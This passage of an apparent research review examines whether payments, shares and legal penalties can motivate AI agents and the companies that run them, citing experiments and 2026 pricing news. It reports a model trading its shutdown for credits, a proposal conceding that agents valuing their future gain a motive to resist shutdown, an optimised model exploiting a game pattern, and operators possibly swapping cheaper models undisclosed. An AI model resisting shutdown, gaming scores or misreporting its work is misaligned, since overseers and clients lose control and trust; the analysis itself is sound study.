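| *Urged to perform well* or not urged | 76.8% |
| *"World-class" writer* or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
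| *Harmful outcome* or no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes had no reliable effect on the quality of the work for any combination of model and task. Widening the gaps in the ranking didn't change this, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a prompt with nothing at stake.

Urging, by contrast, improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. Part of the improvement may be due to length, since the judges tended to favour longer pieces and urging added an average of 66 words to the failure reports. But urging also led to deeper arguments in the essays and more fluent translations.

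Only harmful outcomes changed the quality of the work. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and removed outright refusals before the comparison. The weaker writing might therefore be a mild form of refusal learned in training, rather than a sign that the models work for good outcomes.

### Payoffs in a game

Models respond much more clearly when a game states what each choice is worth to them. In one experiment in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, an agent can answer an easy question of its own, which is worth 0.35, or pay a cost k to uncover a hidden danger in a teammate's problem. Uncovering the danger earns the team a prize of 1, of which the agent gets a share α. Helping is therefore better for the agent if

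α − k > 0.35.

At a cost of 0.1, an agent that cares only about its own payoff should start helping when its share exceeds 45%. The teammate follows a script, so the agent doesn't have to guess what it will do.

Each of five models made 3,015 decisions at various costs and shares. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched between helping and not helping very close to the predicted share, with average errors between 0.013 and 0.030. GPT-5.6 Sol always helped when helping would have raised its payoff by 0.05, and never helped when it would have lowered it by 0.05.

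Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, although it could easily tell which choice had the higher payoff. In its explanations, it sometimes mentioned the loss and put the teammate's safety first. Opus also helped in 46.3% of these cases, but in only 14.8% of those just below the predicted share. So even a model that switches at the predicted share may not be maximising its payoff at other shares.

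Fable no longer acted generously in a fuller version of the game, where the agent also had to write a warning and its teammate, another copy of the model, had to act on it. Fable investigated the danger 55.6% of the time when investigating was free, but only 5.6% of the time when it cost 0.15, even though full cooperation would still have paid both agents more. A principal who had seen only one version of the game would have badly misjudged how Fable responds to incentives.

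In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) put models in a simulated economy. Each model earns credits for tasks, pays 10 credits a round for its computing and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 consistently chose more credits over fewer, but they would also give up some credits for tasks they preferred. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, favoured routine data labelling over tutoring.

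Small changes in wording had large effects. GPT-5.6 Sol often agreed to be shut down to earn 10,000 credits for another model described as its "continuation", but almost never for one described as a "fork", although the descriptions were otherwise identical. Perrault and Wilder warn that results from such a setting may not predict behaviour in other settings.

Neither experiment shows that a model works harder for pay. In both, the model chooses from a short list of options with stated payoffs, and the instructions may imply that it should care about those payoffs. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested also chose consistently between outcomes, but their work did not improve when those outcomes were at stake.

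### Not wanting, not believing or already trying

A model may fail to respond to a promise because it doesn't want the payment, doesn't believe the promise, or is already doing its best. The principal would need a different remedy in each case.

| If the model... | Urging it to try harder | A record of kept promises | A reward it values more |
|---|---|---|---|
| does not want the payment | helps | has no effect | helps |
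| does not believe the promise | helps | helps | has little effect |
| already does its best | has no effect | has no effect | has no effect |

In the writing experiment, urging the models improved their work, which is evidence against the idea that models always do their best. The idea is more plausible for sums and letter codes, where most models already score close to 100%.

If a model doesn't work harder for a promised payment, it is hard to tell whether it doesn't want the payment or doesn't believe the promise. None of the models that Belotti and colleagues tested received any money, and Perrault and Wilder note that models can't receive such payments and might not want money even if they had bank accounts. A model could also reasonably doubt a stranger's offer of $0.50, or a sponsor's promise to save 1,000 lives in return for an essay. An experimenter could separate the two explanations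 by keeping some promises and breaking others, in a way that the model can check, and seeing whether its work changes.

Disbelief is easy to include in the contract model. If the agent thinks it will be paid with probability p, it acts as if its share were pα. A principal who does keep the promise then has a guarantee of

(1 − α)(E[y] − c/(pα)).

In the running example, a 20% share guarantees the principal 64 if the agent is certain it will be paid, but only 48 if it thinks it has a 50% chance of being paid. In the second case, the principal can raise the guarantee to 51 by offering about 28%. If the agent thinks the chance of payment is only 20%, the 20% share guarantees the principal nothing.

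A model that ignores payment may still be a good agent. Carroll's argument requires the agent to care about output, and payment is just one way to achieve this. Suppose training has made a model care about its user's results enough to value each unit of output at 0.2 without being paid. It then chooses as if it had a 20% share, but the principal pays nothing, so the guarantee is 80 instead of 64, as with a free training reward. Training would then be a cheaper way than payment to link the agent's aims to the principal's, provided that the model cares about real output and not just whatever the training measured.

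### Building agents that respond to incentives

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes to replace promises in a prompt with rewards that a program enforces. The proposal is for personal assistants that keep the same account and memory for months. A ledger would record each agent's verified results, which would determine how much computing, memory and authority the agent gets next. Authority would rise in steps, from reading files to sending messages and eventually to spending money.

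Under this proposal, a reward counts as an incentive only if the principal can set it and the agent can see it before acting. The reward must also depend on verified results rather than the agent's own report, and it must change what the agent can do or what it gains. A promise of payment in a prompt changes only the agent's beliefs, and only if the agent believes it and later experience doesn't contradict it.

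The proposed measure of response is elasticity, the percentage change in the principal's return divided by the percentage change in the reward. In a simulation, raising the bonus rate by half increased the return by 1.7%, an elasticity of about 0.04, which is not clearly different from zero. Cutting the agent's authority by 73% lowered the return by 75%, an elasticity of about 1.

This measure doesn't distinguish an agent's motivation from the resources and permissions it has. An assistant without permission to send emails will fail at tasks that require them, however motivated it is. The experiment with real models has the same problem. The success rate rose to 100% when valuable tasks went to a stronger model with a larger thinking budget and every task allowed a second attempt. This setup cost 4.8 times as much, and the added resources didn't depend on anything the agent had earned. A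 cleaner test would keep the resources for the current task fixed and vary only what the agent would receive later for succeeding.

The proposal also relies on the agent valuing future earnings that it could lose. Suppose an agent can earn 10 by neglecting its work once, after which it gets nothing, or earn 8 in every period by working hard. If it values each period at δ times the one before, hard work is worth 8/(1 − δ), so the agent prefers it when δ is at least 0.2. The calculation assumes that the principal always catches neglect and never mistakes bad luck for neglect. If the principal resets the agent after each task, δ is zero, and the threat of losing future earnings gives the agent no reason to work hard.

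*Incentive-Responsive Agents* acknowledges that an agent that values its future for this reason also has a reason to resist shutdown. That would be a new private benefit created by the incentive scheme itself. The proposed safeguards include low initial authority, random audits and an easy way for the principal to reset the agent, but an easy reset also makes the promised future less secure.

### Can legal penalties work on AI systems?

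Some legal scholars think AI agents already respond to incentives well enough for legal incentives to work on them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, observe that an agent with a task adapts to obstacles and costs. If one method fails, it tries another, and if old hardware is slow, it moves the work elsewhere. They argue that a fine or the loss of assets would be another cost, so a competent agent would avoid whatever leads to it. The argument doesn't require AI systems to be conscious. They offer sceptics an interactive simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties, though this is a demonstration, not a controlled experiment.

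Their examples show agents choosing cheaper ways to reach a goal they already have. This supports the assumption that AI agents respond to costs, but is weaker evidence that they will work for a payment unrelated to their goal. Arbel and colleagues answer that money and computing are useful for almost any goal. This is convincing for an agent with long-term plans, but an agent that wants only to finish its current task has no use for money that arrives afterward.

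A payment or penalty also has to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. The problem is worse with AI systems, because one task may involve dozens of temporary copies of several models, and a reward paid to "the model" may not matter to the copy that did the work.

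Their solution is a new kind of company, owned by people but run by AI systems, that can hold property, make contracts and be sued. The systems would need the company's assets to pursue their goals, so they would have reason to protect those assets and to share control only with systems that have the same goals. In the contract model, such a company could also relax limited liability, because it would have money to deposit against damage. But the systems would have an incentive to obey the law only to the extent that they needed the assets.

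### Agents that learn by trial and error

An agent can respond to a contract without understanding it, for example by trying actions and repeating those that pay. Many simple learning methods are "no-regret", meaning that over many rounds their average payoff falls short of the best single action's by an amount that shrinks towards zero.

A fixed share works well with such a learner. If r now stands for the average shortfall per round, the earlier inequalities hold for averages, and the principal gets at least ((1 − α)/α) × (U₀ − r) per round. If r is 0.5 after 1,000 rounds at a 20% share, the principal is guaranteed an average of at least 62 per round, and this guarantee approaches 64 as the agent keeps learning.

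A principal who knows all the agent's possible actions may do better by changing the share over time. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus et al., 2024) studies learners that favour whichever action would have earned the most in total so far. In its example, success is worth 1 to the principal and the agent has three actions.

| Action | Cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
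| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full effort | 1/2 | 1 |

The best fixed shares are one-third, which is just enough to make moderate effort worthwhile, and two-thirds, which is just enough for full effort. Either one earns the principal 1/3 per round. The principal can instead offer slightly more than two-thirds for the first half of the rounds and nothing after that.

During the first half, the agent makes full effort and the principal still earns about 1/3 per round. When the pay stops, full and moderate effort would each have earned the agent about 1/6 per round so far, while doing nothing would have earned zero. After that, full effort loses 1/2 per round and moderate effort only 1/6, so the agent switches to moderate effort. The total earnings credited to moderate effort fall to zero only at the end, so the agent never switches to doing nothing. The principal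 collects 1/2 per round without paying, for an average of 5/12 overall, and the agent ends up with roughly zero.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that if the principal uses only linear contracts, paying a fixed share for a while and then nothing is always the best plan against learners of this kind. In some cases both sides do much better than under the best fixed contract, so the plan need not exploit the agent. But the principal has to know when the relationship will end, and the advantage shrinks as the end date becomes less certain. The advantage disappears if the agent also checks, for each action it has taken, whether a different one would have been better on those occasions. Such an agent would notice that its moderate effort had earned nothing since the pay stopped.

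These results describe an agent that keeps learning. A language model in use normally has fixed parameters, so it can learn from a missed payment only if that experience is stored in its memory or used in later training. It may keep doing what training rewarded long after the reward has stopped, which helps the developer as long as that behavior still suits the task.

In experiments with the teamwork game, a program called GEPA repeatedly rewrote the instructions of a model called Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its score. The team's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while the model almost stopped paying to uncover dangers. It had learned that the option with the highest stated value was always the dangerous one, a pattern built into the game. In Carroll's terms, relying on this pattern was an unknown action that cost less and produced just as much. But with the rewritten instructions, Muse succeeded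 only 12.5% of the time when the pattern no longer held, and never when it was reversed. With its original instructions, it succeeded 89% and 100% of the time, respectively.

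## Does a fixed share work for paying companies that run AI agents?

The operator is the closest match to the farmer, since it pays for its own computing and wants money. It can also hide which model wrote an answer and how long the model ran.

Whether operators take advantage of this is less clear. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* cites an investigation that found it hard to detect a swapped model from its answers alone. Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues note in *Clause for Concern* that no company had officially acknowledged misreporting its model. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point to a milder case, in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, got worse at complex engineering. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed this to letting the model decide how long to think and setting its default effort to medium. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen read this as a provider saving on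 costs, though the changes also made answers faster.

### What token prices and subscriptions reward

Suppose a client needs 100 questions answered, and each correct answer is worth $1. The operator can use a small model, which gets 40 right for $4 of computing, or a large one, which gets 70 right for $13. Both write 500 tokens per question, and the client can't tell them apart. The table gives the operator's profit.

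| Payment | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| $25 subscription | $21 | $12 |
| $0.50 per 1,000 tokens | $21 | $12 |
| 20% of value | $4 | $1 |
| 35% of value | $10 | $11.50 |

The subscription and the token price both favour the small model, because the operator collects $25 whichever model it runs. But doubling the length of every answer from the small model would double the operator's profit to $42 at the token price and cut it to $17 on a subscription.

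A fixed share gives the operator a reason to use the large model only if the share is big enough. The large model costs the operator $9 more and gets 30 more answers right, so the operator earns more by using it only if they are paid more than $0.30 per correct answer.

Competition can give AI companies some of the same incentive as payment by results. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that payment for computing may survive if AI companies compete mainly on performance. If a few sellers dominate, only clients with enough market power could negotiate payment by results. In a third scenario, payment by results spreads because buyers like it.

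### How long to run the model

Sreenivas and Larson, whose operator picks both a model and a number of tokens, assume that accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off:

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−k(x − b))).

Here x is the number of tokens spent on each question, and M is the model's ceiling, the percentage it would get right with unlimited tokens. A larger k means the model approaches its ceiling faster. The first b tokens produce no correct answers.

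With a share α and a cost of c per token, the operator maximises αq(x) − cx. It keeps going until the next token earns only what it costs:

αMk × e^(−k(x − b)) = c.

Writing τ for c/(Mk), the solution is

x = b + ln(α/τ)/k, with accuracy M(1 − τ/α).

If the operator had only one model, the client would keep (1 − α)M(1 − τ/α), which is largest at α = √τ. This is the same function as Carroll's guarantee, with M as the known action's output and Mτ as its cost. But Carroll's principal pays more to limit the damage from unknown actions, while this client knows every model and pays more to buy extra tokens.

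With two models, the operator compares its payoff from each, which is

M(α − τ − τ ln(α/τ)) − cb.

At low shares, the company running the agent typically uses the cheaper model, and at some higher share it may switch to the better one. The client has to compare the best share below that point with the best share above it.

### Two Llama models on maths problems

Sreenivas and Larson fitted this curve to six small open models. Each model answered 2,962 competition problems from the MATH collection and 12,032 multiple-choice questions on many subjects from MMLU-Pro. For each token budget, they counted the questions the model answered correctly within it. The curves accounted for at least 98% of the variation in accuracy.

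One pairing consists of two Llama 3.2 models from Meta, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. On MATH, they have these values:

| | Llama 1B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling (M) | 50 | 82 |
| Speed (k) | 0.00529 | 0.00473 |
| Tokens before any correct answer (b) | 134 | 177 |
| Cost (c) | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| τ | 1.9% | 5.2% |

If a batch has 100 questions and each correct answer is worth 1, c is the cost of using one more token on every question in the batch.

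Sreenivas and Larson calculate that the operator switches to the 3B model at a share of 36.7%. At that share, the first useful token from the 3B model earns the operator about 0.142 and costs 0.02. The gain halves roughly every 147 tokens, so it falls to 0.02 after about 415. Adding the initial 177 gives 592 tokens per question and 70.5 correct answers. The operator receives 25.9, spends 11.8 and is left with 14.0. The 1B model would leave it 13.9. (The two would be exactly equal at 36.3%, because the published values of M and k are rounded.)

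The next table shows what the operator chooses as the share α rises. The last column applies Carroll's formula, ((1 − α)/α) × U₀, where U₀ is the operator's payoff.

| Share | Model used | Correct answers | Operator's payoff | Client keeps | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | 1B | 43.1 | 3.4 | 37.2 | 21.2 |
| 26% | 1B | 46.4 | 8.9 | 34.3 | 25.4 |
| 36% | 1B | 47.4 | 13.6 | 30.3 | 24.2 |
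| 36.7% | 3B | 70.5 | 14.0 | 44.6 | 24.2 |
| 40.9% | 3B | 71.7 | 17.0 | 42.4 | 24.6 |
| 60% | 3B | 75.0 | 31.1 | 30.0 | 20.7 |

If the operator has only these two models, the client does best at the share where the operator switches from one to the other, and it keeps about 45. An operator with only the 3B model would accept 22.7%, and the client would keep 49. The client therefore loses more than 4 because the operator also has the cheaper model.

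At a 36.7% share, the operator would generate 592 tokens per question with the better 3B model and 695 with the 1B model. The number of tokens billed is therefore a poor guide to quality, even when the operator is honest.

Paying for the better model isn't always worthwhile. In a pairing of two DeepSeek models on MATH, the operator switches to the larger one only when its share reaches 73.1%. On the fitted curves, the client would then keep about 21, but if it offered 29% and settled for the smaller model, it would keep about 38.

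### How close did the learned thresholds come?

Sreenivas and Larson tested their predictions on a learning program that played the operator. In each of 2,000 rounds, the program was given a random share, chose a model and a token budget, and received that share of the accuracy on 16 questions, minus the computing cost.

The theory predicted a switch in ten of the 14 pairings across the two question sets. In all ten, the program's threshold was within 16% of the predicted one. The closest was 40.9% against a prediction of 41.0%, and the furthest was 28.6% against 33.9%. For the Llama models on MATH, the program switched at 40.9% rather than the predicted 36.7%. In the other four pairings, it always used the model predicted to dominate.

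Some of this agreement was built in, because the program's inputs included α and ln α, which also appear in the theoretical payoff. A simpler program without these inputs showed similar trends but took longer to learn. Sreenivas and Larson also asked three larger language models to play the operator and maximise profit. These models chose the 3B model more often as the share rose, but they switched less sharply and used too few tokens.

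A second program played the client. It tried 21 different shares over 3,000 rounds against the trained operator and settled on a share close to the theoretical optimum.

A client who is unsure what share will make an operator switch should offer a little too much, because offering too little costs more. If the operator switches only at 40.9%, offering 36.7% would leave the client with about 30 instead of 45. If the operator would have switched at 36.7%, offering 40.9% costs the client only about 2.

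### When the operator adopts an unknown model

Operators often adopt new models, and a client may not know when they do. At a 36.7% share, Carroll's bound still guarantees the client about 24. The worst case for the client is a new model that costs nothing to run and gets slightly more than 38% of the questions right. The operator would earn slightly more from that model than the 14.0 it earns from the 3B model.

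A milder surprise would be for the 1B model to become almost free to run while the 3B model stayed expensive. The operator could then get 50 answers right at almost no cost and earn 18.4, so it would stop using the 3B model. The client's income would fall from 45 to 32.

The share that gets the client the better model is the more sensible choice here, even for a cautious client. A client that cared only about the guarantee would offer about 26%, but that raises the guarantee by only about 1 and costs the client about 10 if there is no surprise.

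The guarantee also assumes that the known models stay available at their known cost. An operator that rents its models from another company can't be sure they will. If both models doubled in price, the operator would go back to the 1B model at a 36.7% share. The client would then get 28, and the guarantee would fall to about 19.

These shares are large because Sreenivas and Larson set computing costs high relative to the value of an answer, mostly so that a switch would occur. They did not measure the costs. In their units, one correct answer is worth only 5,000 tokens from the 3B model. If it were worth 50,000, with the 1B model cheaper in the same proportion, the switch would come at 3.7%. The client's best share would then be about 7%, leaving it 71 with a guarantee of 52. Raising the share to 15% would lift the guarantee to 57 and cost the client only about 3 if there were no surprise.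 This protection costs the client less when the work is worth more relative to the computing.

### Paying by quality score

A client may know which models the operator has but not what they cost to run. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) assumes that the client knows how often each model earns each quality score, and an upper limit on how much more the best model costs than the cheapest. The client wants to pay as little as possible while still getting the operator to use the best model.

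When work either passes or fails, the payment for a pass must be at least the best model's extra cost divided by its lead in pass rate. If the best model costs up to 1 cent more and passes 60% of the time, while the cheaper one passes 40%, the payment is 1/0.2 = 5 cents. If the cheaper model passes 50% of the time, the payment doubles to 10 cents. So the payment depends on how far ahead the best model is, not on how hard the task is. Saig and colleagues tested three sizes of Meta's Code Llama and found that a set of entry-level programming problems required higher payments than a harder set, because the largest model's lead was smaller on the easier problems. Not knowing the exact costs added about 15% to the payment on both sets.

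Paying a company a fixed amount for each pass gives it a fixed share of the value if a failure is worth nothing and every pass is worth the same. For example, paying 5 cents for a result worth 25 cents is a 20% share.

With more than two scores, the best contracts are no longer linear. Saig and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 2 on 80 conversational prompts, with GPT-4 scoring each answer from 1 to 10. They considered only contracts that never pay less for a higher score. The contract with the lowest average cost pays only for answers of the highest quality. It averages $4.82 per million tokens and pays at most $12.20. To limit the largest payment, a client would instead pay nothing for the lowest score, a basic rate for middling scores and a bonus for the highest. That contract averages $5.48 but pays at most $6.63.

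Such a contract works like a statistical test of which model the operator used. Cheaper models also earn middling scores, so a payment for those scores does little to favour the best model. Saig and colleagues prove that the smallest possible maximum payment is

b/(1 − R),

where b is now the limit on the extra cost. R is the probability that the best model fails the test plus the probability that a weaker one passes it. If the best model fails 10% of the time and a weaker one passes 50% of the time, the payment is 2.5 times b.

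A test like this is only as reliable as the client's list of models. An operator could use a cheap, unlisted model that is good at getting high ratings from GPT-4, and the client would pay full price for it. The client in this theoretical model needs no protection against unknown actions, which is the main reason Carroll's argument for a fixed share doesn't apply.

### Checking only some of the work

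Judging an answer properly can cost more than producing it. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, the client first checks a cheap signal, then decides whether to pay for a closer inspection.

One of its examples uses 805 prompts and three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The signal available without inspection is whether an answer is longer than 250 characters. To inspect an answer, a person compares it with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and an answer that wins is worth $2 to the client. Under the best contract, the client has only short answers inspected, and pays $0.47 for each one that wins and $0.03 for any long answer. The operator then chooses GPT-4o, and the client earns $1.00 per prompt on average, 14% more than under the nearest simpler contract, which bases payment on length alone.

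This contract is far from a fixed share, since it pays the operator almost a quarter of the value of a winning short answer but 1.5% of the value of a winning long one. An operator who could write long, worthless answers for almost nothing could collect 3 cents for each. The contract does well because it saves on inspections and because the client knows how the three models behave.

A second example covers software repairs and six OpenAI models. The client runs two tests and then decides whether to run eight more. If tests are cheap, it should run the extra ones only when the first two pass. If tests are more expensive, it should run the extra ones only when the first two fail, and if they are more expensive still, it should not run them at all.

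In theory, a client can cut the cost of inspection almost to zero by inspecting answers at random and paying more for the good ones it finds. It could inspect one answer in a hundred and pay a hundred times as much for a good one, or inspect one in a thousand and pay a thousand times as much. But the promised payment grows without limit as inspections become rarer. No real client could afford such a payment, and few operators would want to depend on one. One remedy is a rule that inspection may only lower the payment, as when a closer look at some code turns up a bug.

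Inspection costs also weaken the case for a fixed share. Suppose honest work costs the operator 1 and is worth 2 to the client, but the client must spend 1 to distinguish it from worthless work that costs the operator nothing. The client must pay the operator at least 1 and spend 1 on checking, which leaves nothing. A share of output can guarantee the client something only if measuring output costs less than the guarantee. In the Llama example, spending 24 on checking would use up the whole guarantee, although the client would still expect to keep about 20 if there were no surprise.

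### What companies charged in 2026

Customer service is the main business in which AI companies already charge by results. According to TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works*, Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that its AI agent, Fin, resolves, and nothing for the others. Zendesk, a competitor, charges only for resolutions that a language model has confirmed within 72 hours, at about $1.20 to $1.50 each. In Built In's *In an AI-Driven Economy, What Are Customers Actually Paying For?* (2026), Intercom says that moving away from charging for each user forced it to improve its product faster, as the theory would predict, but also that it needed new billing tools to manage volatile costs.

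Intercom has since renamed itself Fin, and Salesforce (2026) announced on September 10 that it had completed its purchase of the company, which has more than 30,000 customers. Fin runs on models it trained itself, so clients have little chance of checking which model handled a conversation, but they have less need to check when they pay a fee per resolution.

Salesforce launched its agent product, Agentforce, at $2 per conversation, whether or not the agent solved the problem. After customers complained, Salesforce introduced credits that cost about 10 cents per action. TNW points out that this is still payment for use, because a failed action costs the same as a successful one.

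A fee per resolution is a fixed share only if every resolution is worth the same. Suppose settling a billing dispute saves the client $20 and costs the operator $1.50, while resetting a password saves $5 and costs 10 cents. At $0.99 each, the operator would lose money on disputes, so it would pass them to the client's staff. A 20% share would pay $4 for the dispute and $1 for the password, so the operator would handle both.

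OpenAI has talked about going further. In January, its chief financial officer wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created" in fields such as drug discovery and energy. Friar also imagined, on OpenAI's podcast, licensing the technology to a drug company and receiving "a licensed portion of all its sales", according to 1001rss' *OpenAI's finance chief just dropped some hints*. That would be a linear contract on sales. After some alarm, OpenAI's Kevin Weil said the company had no plans to claim a share of individual users' discoveries. Friar had been referring to interest from large organisations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*.

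These are statements of intent, not terms a customer has signed. The closest thing to a real contract is a pilot in which some of OpenAI's largest customers pay only when the AI completes a job. The Information, a technology news site, reported the pilot in August, but OpenAI has not announced it, and the prices are unknown.

Friar also wrote that for developers who buy access to OpenAI's models, "spend grows in direct proportion to outcomes delivered". Those developers pay for usage, so this is true only if usage and outcomes rise together. In the Llama example they don't, since the better model gets more answers right with fewer tokens.

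Amazon's guidance for businesses goes further towards paying for results. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen quote its suggestion that a company using AI to recruit staff should pay one amount for each successful candidate screened and another for each hire. This payment is linear in two measures of success, but it treats every hire as equally valuable.

### What stops payment in proportion to value?

The two sides first have to agree on what counts as success. A resolved support conversation is fairly easy to define, though a conversation can end because the customer gave up. TNW notes that completion is a matter of judgement for longer jobs with many steps. In *OpenAI Trials Outcome-Based Pricing*, Verdantix expects the approach to suit work with clear criteria for success, good measurements and a direct comparison with the cost of human labour. Much of the work people want AI agents to do has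 none of these features.

Even when a result is measured well, it may be unclear who caused it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* raises this problem for cost savings, which may come from the customer's own efforts. Suppose a company's support costs fall by $20,000 after it adopts an AI agent, but $15,000 of that came from a product repair that reduced complaints. An operator paid 20% of the measured savings gets $4,000, which is 80% of the $5,000 the agent saved.

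An operator may struggle to prove its contribution from a client's revenue figures alone. Fortune's *Buried in OpenAI's latest research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own study of business customers found no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee. This doesn't show that AI produced no value, since many other things affect revenue. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026) reports that Friar has proposed that businesses judge AI by "useful intelligence per dollar", starting with whether it completes work that matters. That may help a client decide what to buy, but it doesn't provide a number that both sides could put in a contract.

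Sales are easier to audit than value, but they leave out the client's costs. If a drug brings in $1 billion and costs $900 million to develop, make and sell, a 10% share of sales takes the entire profit. A share of profit avoids this, but it gives the client a reason to overstate its costs. Sreenivas and Larson assume that both sides know what a correct answer is worth to the client. Without that assumption, the operator also has to worry about what the client is hiding.

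Giving the operator a share also weakens the client's incentive to contribute its own effort. Suppose the client could spend $8 preparing its data for the agent, which would add $10 of value. If the operator takes 25%, the client keeps only $7.50 of the gain, so it won't do it. Carroll's model doesn't have this problem because the principal only sets the contract. A company that works alongside an AI agent has the same free-rider problem as the teams that Dai and Toikka studied.

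Payment by results also moves risk to the operator. If each attempt costs 40 cents and half succeed, the operator needs 80 cents per success to break even, and it will want more if it dislikes uncertainty. If the agent is helping to develop a drug, the operator might wait years to be paid. Payment by results doesn't transfer all the risk, because losing a fee does little to deter harm that is much larger than the fee or more than the operator could pay for.

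In a survey that the research firm Futurum Group published in May, cited by TNW, more buyers preferred to pay for use (43%) than for outcomes (27%).
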